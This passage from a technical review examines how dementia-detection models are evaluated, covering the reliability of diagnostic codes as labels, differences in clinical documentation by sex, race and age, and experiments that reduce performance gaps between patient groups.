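After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the odds of a new diagnosis were 31% higher with the marker and survey than with usual care (95% interval 5% to 64% higher). With the marker alone, the odds were 16% lower, but the interval ran from 37% lower to 11% higher, so the marker may have had no effect. Only 21% of the patients offered the survey completed it, which makes the size of the combined effect surprising. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the survey made doctors trust the marker more. The trial had no clinics that used the survey alone, so it can't show what the marker added. Each arm had only three clinics, so differences between clinics could also have affected the result.

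The marker had some predictive value. In the clinics that used both tools, 1,825 patients did not complete the survey. The marker flagged 663 of them, and 24.0% of those were diagnosed with dementia within a year, compared with 11.3% of those it did not flag. These counts imply a sensitivity of about 55% and a specificity of about 67%, well below the 76% and 80% from earlier tests. The trial used a stricter cut-off than those tests, which should lower sensitivity but raise specificity. Unrecorded dementia among the flagged patients could make the specificity look lower than it was. The doctors also knew which patients had been flagged and may have diagnosed more of them as a result, which would raise the apparent sensitivity.

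The main results don't compare the marker's accuracy or the effect of the alerts between men and women or between racial groups. The survey may have reached some patients more easily than others, since only 40% of older patients in this health system had an active portal account, and some needed a translation. Kleiman and colleagues had planned an identical trial at a health system in south Florida where 45% of patients are Hispanic. Boustani and colleagues report only on Indianapolis, so the trial doesn't yet show whether the combined approach works for other populations.

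## Who gets diagnosed, and what gets written in the notes

The external test of eRADAR and the Indianapolis trial both treated a recorded diagnosis as the correct answer. For dementia to be recorded, somebody has to notice the symptoms and mention them, a clinician has to write them down, and somebody has to enter a code. If one of these steps fails more often for men, for younger people or in one kind of hospital, a model's training data will miss more cases in that group or setting. Researchers can measure how many cases the record misses by comparing it with an independent assessment.

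### Codes against an outside assessment

The Health and Retirement Study interviews a nationally representative sample of older Americans every two years and tests their memory and thinking. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) linked the 2018 answers of 7,901 respondents aged 65 or over to their Medicare billing records. The team counted a respondent as coded if at least one bill from 2016 to 2018 contained a code they rated as likely to mean dementia. The survey doesn't diagnose dementia, so the team estimated who had it using a formula that combines test scores, daily functioning and personal characteristics. Earlier researchers developed the formula using 856 participants who had a full clinical assessment.

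By this estimate, about 12% of respondents had dementia, and only half of them had a code. The table shows how this varied between groups. Its figures are calculated from the published make-up of the coded and uncoded groups, so they are approximate and have no confidence intervals.

| Group | People with dementia who have a code | People without dementia who have a code | Coded people who have dementia |
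|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.1% | 69% |
| Men | 44% | 2.7% | 64% |
| Women | 53% | 3.4% | 71% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 52% | 1.7% | 36% |
| Aged 75 to 84 | 46% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Aged 85 and over | 52% | 7.1% | 87% |
| White | 49% | 2.7% | 70% |
| Black | 53% | 3.6% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 52% | 5.6% | 52% |

Men with dementia were less likely than women to have a code. Gianattasio and colleagues state the opposite in their text, but in their figures women made up 67% of the cases with a code and 59% of the cases without one.

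The share of dementia cases with a code changed little with age, but codes were much less reliable in younger people. Only about a third of coded people under 75 had dementia by the survey's estimate, compared with 87% of those aged 85 and over, mainly because dementia is rare under 75 (about 2% in this survey). If a model were trained on these codes, a much larger share of its positive examples would be wrong among younger patients. This may partly explain why Decipher-AI, which Magdamo and colleagues scored against codes, had a lower AUC under 75. The survey's formula could also have missed some younger people with dementia, since a 68-year-old with early Alzheimer's disease might have a correct diagnosis from a specialist and still do well on a short test.

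Similar shares of Black, Hispanic and White respondents with dementia had a code, but Hispanic respondents without dementia were about twice as likely as White ones to have one. Gianattasio and colleagues advise caution about the Hispanic results, because few of the 856 people whose data were used to develop the formula were Hispanic. The formula also uses a separate cut-off for each racial and ethnic group, chosen to make it about equally accurate across groups.

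Severity mattered more than any of these traits. Codes identified 59% of people with dementia who had trouble with everyday tasks such as managing money, and 32% of those who did not. So the positive examples in a coded dataset come disproportionately from people with more advanced disease, and a model trained on them has fewer early cases to learn from. The share of cases with a code also ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in the group of states around Tennessee and Alabama, though this variation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Rural and urban areas differed by only three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

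The 50% figure is probably too low, because the formula overestimates how many people have dementia, and anyone it wrongly counts as a case is likely to have no code. However, *Validation of Claims Algorithms to Identify Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (2022), an earlier comparison with the same survey, also found low sensitivity, between 31% and 57% depending on the rule for reading the codes.

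### Studies with in-person diagnoses

Codes did better at the Mayo Clinic, where researchers regularly examine a population-based sample of older people for dementia. Vassilaki, Fu and colleagues (2023) followed 5,316 participants who did not have dementia at the start and checked whether codes and dementia drugs identified those who developed it. Sensitivity was 0.70 and specificity 0.95. False negatives and false positives were both more common among older participants and those who began the study with MCI. Zhu, Ornstein and colleagues, who studied a largely minority cohort in New York, also found that older people were more likely to have a mistaken dementia diagnosis in their claims.

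Among Mayo participants with dementia, those without a diagnostic code had more functional limitations than those with one, the reverse of the pattern in the national survey. The study design may explain this, because Vassilaki and colleagues counted only codes entered up to one year after the research diagnosis. Someone who was already frail at the start and developed dementia soon afterwards had less time to acquire a code than someone who developed it ten years later.

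The evidence on race is mixed. *Identification of Dementia in Recent Medicare Claims Data* (2022) compared Medicare claims with the annual dementia evaluations of 1,054 participants in cohorts run by the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago. White people made up 90% of the cases that claims found and 75% of those that claims missed. With 136 cases and an overall sensitivity of 79%, these shares imply that claims found about 82% of White participants with dementia and about 60% of the others. Only about 18 participants with dementia were not White, so the size of this gap is very uncertain.

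*Evaluating linked ICD-10 Medicare claims data* (Bhattacharyya, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample from the same centre, 1,869 people of whom 21% were Black. All six definitions of dementia it tested were less accurate for older participants, minority racial groups, and people with depressive symptoms or a history of stroke. The definitions were 87% to 90% accurate overall, no better than classifying everyone as not having dementia, which would have been 90.7% accurate.

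The results may conflict partly because the reference labels differ. The Rush researchers examined people in person, while the national survey used a formula that earlier researchers had adjusted by race. But the national survey is a random sample of Americans, unlike the Rush cohorts. Neither design settles whether codes across the United States miss more Black people with dementia than White people.

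### Where the code was entered

Where a patient received a dementia code is a strong clue to whether the code is right. *Evaluation of Claims-Based Ascertainment of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Festa, Price and colleagues, 2022) studied 37,200 Medicare patients of Mass General Brigham. Three expert clinicians decided from the health records who had dementia, and the study compared their decisions with a standard list of codes that Medicare uses.

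| Source of the dementia codes | Patients | Confirmed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 821 | 31% |
| Outpatient clinic only | 876 | 48% |
| Two or more settings | 2,176 | 77% |

Older people in hospital often develop delirium, a sudden confusion brought on by illness, and the code list includes it. The list also includes "age-related physical debility", which isn't a cognitive diagnosis. A model that uses hospital codes as labels could therefore learn to flag notes about acute confusion and raise false alarms for patients who recover once an infection clears. Sex made little difference by comparison. Across all three sources, reviewers confirmed dementia in 62% of the women with a code and 59% of the men.

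By this test, codes identified 84% of people with dementia (2,362 of 2,806), compared with 50% in the national survey. The two studies used different code lists and populations, but the reference label probably matters too. Festa and colleagues could confirm dementia only if the record contained evidence of it. People with dementia whose doctors never noticed or recorded a memory problem were therefore counted as not having it, so missing them didn't lower the measured sensitivity. Chart review can show how many documented cases lack a code, but it will miss most cases that were never documented.

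Nursing home records can give an accurate prevalence of dementia while misidentifying which residents have it. In *Sensitivity of Nursing Home Cost Comparisons to Method of Dementia Diagnosis Ascertainment*, an expert panel found dementia in 48% of residents, Medicare claims in 39% and the homes' own medical charts in 37%. Counting a resident as having dementia if either the chart or the claims recorded it gave 49%, almost the same as the panel, but identified only 77% of the panel's cases. Among 100 residents, this combined rule would miss 11 of the 48 with dementia and wrongly include 12 others. A health system that checked only its overall prevalence figure would not notice these 23 errors.

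There is less evidence on how recording varies with age in a given setting. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported on a comparison of hospital claims with a second measure of dementia. In 2017, dementia appeared in 79% of the claims for patients aged 66 to 74 and in more than 85% for older patients. Women were slightly more likely than men to have the diagnosis on the claim, and people of Asian descent were less likely than White people. These figures cover billing after a hospital stay, so they don't show whether doctors also write less about memory in younger patients' notes.

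### Why a model can look better against codes

Researchers can test the effect of the label directly by training the same kind of model on the same patients with two different labels. The Cache County study in Utah, which made this possible, enrolled 90% of the county's permanent residents aged 65 or over in 1995 and assessed them for dementia four times over about a decade. Each time, a panel of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for everyone who might have the disease.

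*Predicting the onset of Alzheimer's disease and related dementia* linked about 4,200 of these people to hospital and Medicare records. The models predicted dementia a year ahead from age, sex and groups of diagnosis codes, with all dementia codes removed. They used no notes, drugs or test results. The best model, a random forest (which averages the votes of many decision trees), had an AUC of 0.67 when the label was the panel's diagnosis and 0.77 when it was a dementia code in the same records.

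Age was the most influential input, nearly five times as important as heart failure, which ranked second. In Collyer and colleagues' Australian data, age alone also had an AUC of 0.67, so the codes for other diseases may have added very little. The researchers think the higher figure makes sense because the inputs and the label were then both diagnosis codes.

In an invented practice of 1,000 patients, half see a doctor often and half rarely, and 50 people in each half have dementia. Doctors enter a dementia code for 45 of the 50 cases among the frequent visitors and for 15 of the 50 among the others. A score of 1 for every frequent visitor and 0 for everybody else has an AUC of 0.50 against the true diagnoses, which is no better than chance. Against the codes its AUC is 0.63, because 75% of the coded patients are frequent visitors, compared with 48% of the uncoded ones. The score reflects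 who gets a diagnosis, and using it to choose whom to invite for memory tests would favour the patients who need them least.

A second explanation for the gap in Cache County is that people with diagnosis codes tend to have more advanced disease, which may be easier to predict. Under either explanation, an AUC measured against diagnosis codes overstates how well a model would find the people whom doctors miss. The study can't show whether the overstatement is larger for some racial groups, because 98% of participants were non-Hispanic White.

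Codes can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men have dementia and that 44 of the 100 have a code, as in the national survey, while none of the other 900 does. If a new version of a classifier finds 30 more of the men whose dementia has no code, and is otherwise the same, scoring it against the codes counts those 30 men as false positives.

| Men flagged | Old version | New version |
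|---|---|---|
| Dementia and a code | 35 | 35 |
| Dementia but no code | 10 | 40 |
| No dementia | 20 | 20 |
| PPV against codes | 54% | 37% |
| True PPV | 69% | 79% |
| True sensitivity | 45% | 75% |

Measured against codes, the new version finds no additional cases and raises 30 more false alarms, so the developer would probably reject it. The same problem arises in training, where each of these 30 men is a negative example, so training lowers the model's scores for notes like theirs.

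The penalty is larger for the group with fewer codes, as in the earlier example of two clinics with different coding habits. If doctors record a diagnosis code for a smaller share of men with dementia than of women with dementia, an auditor might see a lower PPV for men, conclude that the model over-flags them and raise the threshold for men. More men with dementia would then go undetected.

### Separate models for Black and White veterans

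Researchers can avoid this penalty by reading the charts of patients without codes. Shao, Todd and colleagues (2023) did so for US veterans in *Identifying probable dementia in undiagnosed Black and White Americans using machine learning*, extending the 2019 study of undiagnosed veterans. They were concerned that earlier models, trained mostly on White patients, might continue the underdiagnosis of dementia in Black people, so they trained one model on Black veterans and another on White veterans.

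Each model learned from 5,000 veterans with a dementia code and 5,000 without one. It used three years of records from before the first dementia code or, for veterans without one, before a randomly chosen visit. Software sorted the words in the notes into about 850 recurring topics. The models combined these topics with age, sex, drugs, procedures, types of note and diagnosis codes other than dementia codes. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, scored each veteran.

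The team scored a new sample of 10,000 veterans of each race who had no dementia diagnosis code or dementia drug, and chose 600 from each group for chart review. Three specialists in geriatric medicine or psychiatry read the charts without knowing the scores, and recorded dementia as probable, possible or absent. The table combines probable and possible cases, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Black veterans | White veterans |
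|---|---|---|
| Dementia in the 600 charts | 92 (15.3%) | 57 (9.5%) |
| Estimated share of all 10,000 | 4.1% (3.2–6.2) | 3.6% (2.3–6.3) |
| AUC | 0.86 (0.59–0.95) | 0.77 (0.59–0.90) |
| Sensitivity, flagging the top 10% | 0.61 (0.40–0.76) | 0.43 (0.24–0.67) |
| PPV, flagging the top 10% | 0.26 (0.21–0.31) | 0.15 (0.12–0.20) |

The figures of 15.3% and 9.5% overstate the rates of undiagnosed dementia because the team picked only 200 of each 600 charts at random. It took the other 400 from the quarter of veterans with the highest scores, including 300 from the top tenth. A model that ranks patients well puts more true cases into such a sample, so the difference between the two figures partly reflects how well each model worked. After the team corrected for the sampling, the estimates were 4.1% and 3.6%, with heavily overlapping intervals. The study is weak evidence that undiagnosed dementia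 was more common among the Black veterans.

The difference in PPV is better supported, since the intervals barely overlap. If each model flagged the top 1,000 of 10,000 veterans, about 260 of the flagged Black veterans and 150 of the flagged White veterans would have dementia. The slightly higher prevalence among Black veterans explains only two or three percentage points of the eleven-point PPV gap. Most of the rest comes from the higher sensitivity of the Black veterans' model, although chance may have contributed. At a looser cut-off that flags the top quarter, Shao and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.89 for Black veterans and 0.58 for White veterans, but both intervals are more than 40 percentage points wide.

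Shao and colleagues conclude that race-specific models can help identify undiagnosed dementia, particularly in Black patients. The results support that, but they don't show that splitting the data by race helped. To test that, the team would have had to train a single model on all 20,000 veterans and score it on the same charts. With twice as much training data, the single model might have done as well or better for both groups.

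Shao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could not diagnose dementia if the notes didn't mention relevant symptoms, so the model may have caught some cases that reviewers couldn't confirm. If clinicians wrote less about memory for one group, reviewers would find fewer cases in that group and the model's PPV there would look lower. Scoring these veterans against dementia codes would still have been far worse, because none of them had a code and both PPVs would have been zero.

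About 97% of the 1,200 veterans in the chart review were men, which leaves roughly 35 women, too few to compare the sexes. The average age was about 70, and everyone had at least two visits with notes in each of three consecutive years. The results may not apply to veterans who rarely see a doctor, whose records would contain less for the model and the reviewers to read.

### What doctors write about women and men

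Even if its labels are perfect, a classifier that reads notes also depends on what clinicians choose to write. Kuipers, Overmars and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients*, compared notes on women and men at the university hospital memory clinic in Utrecht, the Netherlands. They collected 1,036 letters about 915 patients, written between 2011 and 2023, and kept only the section on the patient's history. A program called MedCAT matched phrases in it to standard medical terms and marked each one as present ("she regularly gets lost") or explicitly absent ("she doesn't get lost").

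The team took the 25 features that doctors most often recorded as present and the 25 they most often recorded as absent, and tested whether each was more common in letters about one sex. They ran every test with and without adjusting for age. The adjustment made little difference because the women were 66 on average and the men 67.

| Recorded as present | Letters about women | Letters about men |
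|---|---|---|
| Memory problems | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Forgetting what they wanted to do | 52.7% | 46.9% |
| Using a calendar as a memory aid | 15.4% | 10.4% |
| Headache | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Getting angry easily | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Stress | 6.2% | 2.3% |

Doctors recorded memory problems, the central complaint, almost equally often for both sexes. Seven of the 25 features recorded as present differed between the sexes at the usual 5% level, including every feature in the table except memory problems, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two differences in 25 tests, so some of the seven may be real, but the study can't show which. The team also treated each letter as a separate observation although some patients had several, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

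The results are mildly reassuring for a model that would run in a memory clinic, where a doctor asks every patient about memory. They are less informative about general practice, where a doctor may ask about memory only when something prompts it. A classifier trained on these letters could still pick up the smaller differences. If irritability were a useful sign of dementia and doctors recorded it more often for men, a model that relied on it would detect a larger share of the men with dementia than of the women.

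### Symptoms, attention and wording

A symptom may appear more often in the notes of one sex because those patients have it more often, because they mention it more readily, or because doctors ask them about it more. Kuipers and colleagues found that doctors noted headache more often for women, both as present and as absent. If the only difference were that women had more headaches, doctors should have recorded its absence less often for them. The pattern suggests that doctors asked women about headache more, or at least wrote down the answer more often. Relatives may also influence the record, since the partner who describes a patient's behaviour is often of the opposite sex and may notice or report different things.

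Kuipers and colleagues had no reliable diagnoses or cognitive test scores for their patients, so they could not compare women and men with the same disease at the same stage. Alzheimer's disease is more common in women, and a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes behaviour is more common in men. Some of the differences in the letters might therefore accurately describe different illnesses. The team presents its findings as differences in documentation and doesn't claim that the symptoms themselves differ.

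An independent assessment of who has dementia can separate differences in how common it is from differences in how often it is diagnosed, at least for diagnosis codes. According to *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, 10.8% of women and 7.9% of men on Medicare had a dementia diagnosis between 2017 and 2019. These rates alone don't show whether women have more dementia or doctors diagnose it in them more readily. The national survey of Gianattasio and colleagues suggests that both are true. In that survey, an estimated 13.6% of the women and 9.9% of the men had dementia, while 10.1% of the women and 6.8% of the men had a code. If codes had found the same share of cases in men as in women, about 7.7% of the men would have had one. Unequal detection therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between the coded rates, and most of the gap reflects a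 difference in how common dementia is. This calculation is subject to the survey formula's errors, and the formula may not be equally accurate for women and men.

Researchers could do the same for notes by giving patients a standard cognitive test and comparing what doctors had written about people with equal scores. Wang and colleagues came close to this design, since all their patients had normal scores and those in deprived neighbourhoods still had fewer memory concerns in their notes. But patients with normal scores may still experience different symptoms, and the study did not track symptoms independently of the notes. Chart reviews like those of Shao and colleagues and Festa and colleagues can't separate differences in disease from differences in the attention patients received, because the reviewer sees only what somebody wrote.

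Software can add its own differences in wording. Some systems, such as the GPT-4o method of Leng and colleagues, use a language model to summarise notes before another step classifies the patient, so a symptom left out of the summary never reaches the classifier. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether summaries change with the patient's gender. Rickman made a gender-swapped copy of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

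Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, which covered the summaries' sentiment, word frequency and themes. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models tested. Its summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, while its summaries of the female versions more often played down the person's needs. The other two models, both from 2019, showed some variation.

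Rickman's experiment, like the radiology test that changed only a patient's stated race and sex, isolates the model's contribution and can't detect differences in what staff had written. Rickman also did not test dementia detection, so it is unknown whether Gemma's milder summaries would have caused a classifier to miss more women. A developer could find out by running a classifier on the summaries of both versions of each record and counting how often the answer changes. Llama 3 and the version of Gemma that Rickman used date from 2024, so the test would need repeating for whichever model a health system uses.

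## Experiments that change the training data or the model

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a gap between groups by training the same kind of model several times, changing one thing each time, and comparing the groups again. None of the most relevant experiments tested a dementia classifier that reads clinical notes. Two used diagnosis codes and other structured data, three used recordings or transcripts of speech, and one used clinical notes but looked for drug abuse. They show which remedies can work and what drawbacks they have, but a health system shouldn't expect the same figures from its own notes.

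### Varying the racial mix

The matched Stanford sample described earlier came from an experiment on race. Banda and colleagues trained models to recognise dementia, Alzheimer's disease, MCI and Parkinson's disease from diagnoses, procedures, drugs and other coded data. The models did not read notes, and race was not an input. For each condition, the team put together the training data in four ways:

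- all patients together;
- equal numbers from each racial group, so that no group had more patients than the smallest;
- patients from one group only;
- patients from every group except one.

The team then tested the models on held-out patients, one racial group at a time. It compared scores using a measure called variation, which is |1 − (score ÷ comparison score)|. If a model's accuracy is 0.80 overall and 0.74 in one group, the variation is 7.5%. An accuracy of 0.86 would also give 7.5%, so the measure shows the size of a difference but not which group is worse off.

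For some algorithms, performance varied by 3% to 30% between populations, so leaving race out of the inputs did not guarantee equal performance. But the differences were neither widespread nor consistent. The accuracy of random forests trained on a single racial group and tested on the others varied by less than 8% for dementia and Alzheimer's disease, and by up to 27% for the other conditions. Sensitivity varied more than accuracy. Training on equal numbers from each group did not noticeably reduce the variation.

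Some of the larger differences may be due to chance. Native American patients made up 0.22% of the 8,292 people with MCI, or about 18 people. The team kept a quarter of its data for testing, which leaves four or five Native American cases and as many controls. One more error would therefore change accuracy for this group by about 11 percentage points. The two conditions with the least variation also had the most cases.

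Leaving a group out of the training data reduced performance by up to 26%, and Banda and colleagues suspect that the largest falls came from removing White patients. They made up 78% of people with dementia and a recorded race, so leaving them out also cut the training data by more than three-quarters. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing a racial group from that of losing so many patients. Removing the same number of patients at random would have shown how much of the fall was due to sample size.

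A model trained on one racial group worked nearly as well on the others, which is mildly reassuring about dementia models that use codes. The result may not hold for models that use notes, because doctors' wording may differ between groups in ways that codes don't capture. The labels came from keywords and codes in the records, so the experiment could not show whether doctors miss dementia more often in some groups. Race was missing for up to 23% of the patients, and the team left them out of the comparison.

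### Adding synthetic patients

Liu and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tried to close a gap by changing the balance of the training data. They studied two cohorts from one Minnesota county. The research cohort had 3,041 people, 679 of whom had dementia diagnosed by a panel that had examined them. The population cohort had 19,572 people, 7,335 of whom had a dementia code. Four types of model used five years of diagnosis and procedure codes, plus age, sex and a marker for years without a visit, to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. The models did not use notes or cognitive tests.

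The team compared groups by balanced error rate, the average of the share of people with dementia whom the model misses and the share without dementia whom it wrongly flags. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has a balanced error rate of (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.15, and random guessing gives 0.50. The measure gives both kinds of error equal weight however rare dementia is. Like the geometric mean that Ez-zizi and colleagues used, it does not show which of the two error rates is higher in a group.

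Liu and colleagues measured socioeconomic status by the neighbourhood's national rank on the Area Deprivation Index, by its rank within the state, and by a housing index that describes the person's own home. Of the people with low status on the housing index, only 12% also had low status on the national ranking and 40% on the state ranking.

The table gives the results for the random forest. The relative gap is the lower-status group's error rate minus the higher-status group's, divided by the higher-status group's rate, so a negative gap means the lower-status group did better.

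| Cohort and measure | Error rate, higher status | Error rate, lower status | Relative gap | Gap after balancing on that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, national ranking | 0.301 | 0.326 | 8% | −6% |
| Research, state ranking | 0.278 | 0.363 | 30% | 4% |
| Research, housing index | 0.294 | 0.318 | 8% | 2% |
| Population, national ranking | 0.258 | 0.277 | 7% | −2% |
| Population, state ranking | 0.248 | 0.264 | 6% | 2% |

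The gap also differed by sex. In the research cohort, the random forest's error rate was 0.38 for men with low status on the housing index and 0.27 for other men. Women with low status had a lower error rate than other women, 0.28 compared with 0.33. Pooling the sexes would have shown only a small disadvantage for people with low status.

Liu and colleagues balanced the training data with synthetic oversampling, which creates artificial patients for the smaller group. The method picks a real patient from that group, finds the five most similar ones, and creates a new patient whose values lie between those of the first patient and one of the five. For example, a patient with four visits for high blood pressure and a similar patient with eight might produce a synthetic patient with five. The team kept the proportion of people with dementia the same and did not change the test data.

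Balancing on a measure narrowed the gap on that measure for all four types of model in both cohorts, but this may be partly because the models got worse for people with higher status. Liu and colleagues report that balancing usually improved results for the lower-status group and slightly reduced overall performance, so the higher-status group must have lost accuracy. The exception was the housing index in the research cohort, where three of the four types of model improved for both groups.

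The number of synthetic patients also matters. About 90 people in the research cohort's training data had low status on the national ranking, against about 2,040 who didn't. Making the groups equal would take about 1,950 synthetic patients, or 22 for each real low-status patient. With the housing index, it would take fewer than three for each. Synthetic patients are blends of real ones, so they can't add kinds of patients missing from those 90. Banda and colleagues avoided the technique because it can add unrepresentative data.

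### Do the reported gaps hold up?

Liu and colleagues mark nearly every difference between higher-status and lower-status groups as statistically significant, which the data can't support. For men in the research cohort, the random forest's error rate was 0.54 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.88) in the group with low status on the national ranking and 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) in the other group. They call the first rate "significantly higher", although its interval contains the other interval entirely.

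Only 35 people in the cohort had both dementia and low status on this ranking. The test set was 30% of the cohort, so it would have included about ten of them, about five of whom would have been men. Missing one more of the five would raise the group's error rate by 0.10. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.18 and 0.03, so the difference of 0.26 is only about 1.4 standard errors and is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16).

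The discrepancy probably comes from how the team ran its t tests. A t test compares many values from one group with many from another, but each group has only one error rate per model. The team doesn't report which values it used. The only repeated error rates described in the article come from bootstrapping, in which the team redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. Bootstrapping is a sound way to get an interval, but a t test on the 1,000 recalculated rates treats them as independent observations, which shrinks the apparent standard error by a factor of about 32. The difference between 0.54 and 0.28 would then be about 45 standard errors, and redrawing the same patients 10,000 times would inflate that figure further.

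The published results fit this explanation. Of the 60 comparisons between status groups across the two cohorts, 59 are marked as significant. One of these is a difference of 0.004 between the status groups among women in the population cohort (0.261 against 0.265), although the interval for the second figure is 0.20 to 0.33. The only comparison not marked as significant is 0.3709 against 0.3715.

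A few gaps are large enough to remain under a fairer test. Among men in the research cohort, a naive Bayes model had an error rate of 0.57 (0.50 to 0.63) for those with low status on the housing index and 0.39 (0.33 to 0.44) for the others. With men and women combined, the lower-status group had the higher error rate in 19 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same people, but a modest disadvantage for lower-status patients seems likely. The disadvantage also appeared in the cohort with panel diagnoses, so missing codes can't be the only cause. In the population cohort, people with lower status on the national ranking averaged 0.71 years out of five without a recorded visit, compared with 0.54 for the others.

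Small numbers also affect the finding that fixing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. When the team balanced the research cohort on the housing index, the random forest's gap on the national ranking grew from 8% to 25% in the results table, though the text gives 30%. When the team balanced on the state ranking instead, the gap on the national ranking became −30%, so the lower-status group now did much better. With about ten cases in that group, one more missed case moves the gap by about 17 percentage points, so these swings may be mostly noise.

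The gap on a measure that the team had not balanced widened in seven of 32 comparisons across the two cohorts. Liu and colleagues did not test the changes in the gaps for significance, and they describe the improvements as descriptive evidence. The low overlap between the measures is still a good reason to expect side effects, because a developer who balances by neighbourhood adds few of the people who live in poor housing in better-off neighbourhoods.

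Liu and colleagues also estimate how many more patients the naive Bayes model would misclassify in the lower-status group, as defined by the housing index. With the sexes combined, the balanced error rate was 0.46 in that group and 0.39 in the higher-status group, from which they conclude that the model would misclassify 69 more people per 1,000. This is only right if half of the 1,000 have dementia. Among ordinary patients, with a prevalence of 5%, almost all errors would be false positives, and the balanced error rate isn't enough to calculate how many more there would be.

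### Giving some patients more weight

Developers can also keep the same patients in the training data and make errors on some groups count for more during training, which is called reweighting. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting with oversampling and several other methods. They used speech recordings of up to 30 seconds from 2,058 people and trained two models to classify speakers as healthy or as having MCI or Alzheimer's disease.

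Sensitivity was about 46% for people aged 80 or over, compared with 77% to 83% for younger groups. Oversampling raised the oldest group's sensitivity to 50% in one model and did little in the other. Giving rarer groups more weight raised it to 59% in one model and 55% in the other, without reducing performance in the other groups. This was the most consistent gain of any method, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained.

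A shortage of older speakers can't fully explain the gap. People over 80 made up 35% of the dataset, while those aged 65 or under made up 12% and still did better. Normal ageing changes speech, which may make early disease harder to detect in an 85-year-old. If so, giving older speakers extra weight can make the model flag more of them, but it can't add information that the recordings lack. Haghbin and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose a remedy that suits the model, since the same method worked differently in the two they tested.

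### Removing age from the model

Reweighting changes how much each patient counts in training. Other methods aim to stop the model from using a trait, such as age, at all. If most older people in a dataset have dementia, the model can learn to treat signs of age as signs of disease. It then does well on that dataset but wrongly flags healthy older people elsewhere.

Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz (2018), in *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia*, tried to prevent this with speech data. They used 395 descriptions of a picture from DementiaBank, a public collection, and 245 transcripts of interviews and speeches given by 17 famous people, eight of whom had dementia. They extracted 413 features from each sample, such as speech rate, pause length and range of vocabulary.

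Their method trains three neural networks together. One compresses the 413 features into a short list of numbers. A classifier uses the list to predict dementia, and an adversary uses it to predict the speaker's age. Training rewards the compressing network when the classifier succeeds and when the adversary fails, so that network learns to keep what indicates dementia and discard what indicates age. After training, the model doesn't need a new patient's age as input.

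Zhu and colleagues split the speakers into two age groups and added the difference in false positive rates to the difference in rates of missed cases. On DementiaBank, the simplest version of the method cut this sum from 0.17 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.75. On the famous speakers, the sum fell from 0.37 to 0.22 and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.64. With five age groups, all four versions of the method still brought a significant improvement on the famous speakers, but only one did on DementiaBank. Zhu and colleagues point out that each group then had only about 16 samples in each round of testing.

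They also tried older statistical adjustments, including residualisation, which subtracts from each feature the value expected at the speaker's age. Its simpler form slightly widened the gap on DementiaBank, to 0.21, and lowered accuracy by three points. Weighting the samples to cancel out the link with age narrowed the gap to 0.11 but lowered accuracy by seven points.

Part of the argument for removing age is weak. Zhu and colleagues report that a neural network estimated age from the DementiaBank features with an average error of 15.5 years, and take this as proof that the features reveal age. But the speakers' ages had a standard deviation of 9.0 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have had an average error of at most 9.0 years. Better evidence is that an ordinary neural network classified 94% of speakers over 80 as having dementia, although this is partly because dementia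 was common in that group.

Removing age also makes predicted risks less accurate within each age group, as in the earlier example of models with and without age. Removing age makes most sense when the link between age and dementia in the training data comes from how researchers recruited people.

### Removing gender

Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, applied a similar idea to gender and edited the model after training. They first compared how well BERT, a transformer model, performed for men and women on two sets of transcripts. Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The gap between the sexes was 0.055 on DementiaBank and 0.152 on a set of interviews. After the team balanced the data, the gaps were 0.068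 and 0.102, so equal numbers alone did not remove them.

The team trained two copies of the same pretrained model, one to detect dementia and the other to tell whether a healthy speaker was a man or a woman. It then listed the weights (the model's internal numbers) that changed most in each copy. Weights on both lists probably help with both tasks, and the team set them to zero in the dementia model. Other versions of the method zero the weights that appear only on the gender list, or all the weights on it.

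In one experiment, the team tested the method on an extreme change in patient mix. They made dementia five times as common among men as among women in the training data and reversed that ratio in the test data. The training data had equal numbers of men and women and an overall prevalence of 50%, so 83% of the men and 17% of the women had dementia. The unedited model scored 0.83, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.23. With 10% of the weights masked, the model scored 0.80 and the difference was 0.03.

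A loss of 0.03 seems acceptable for a much smaller gap, but the evidence is thin. The test set had 150 examples, and with this mix only 12 or 13 of them were healthy women, so one false flag more or less would change the women's rate by about 8 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets are small and that the repeated sampling created many duplicates. The result is also one example from a range of masking levels, and a developer would have to choose the level using separate data. Clinical notes readily reveal a patient's sex, so the method might have to remove more weights there and lose more performance.

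### Removing the hospital

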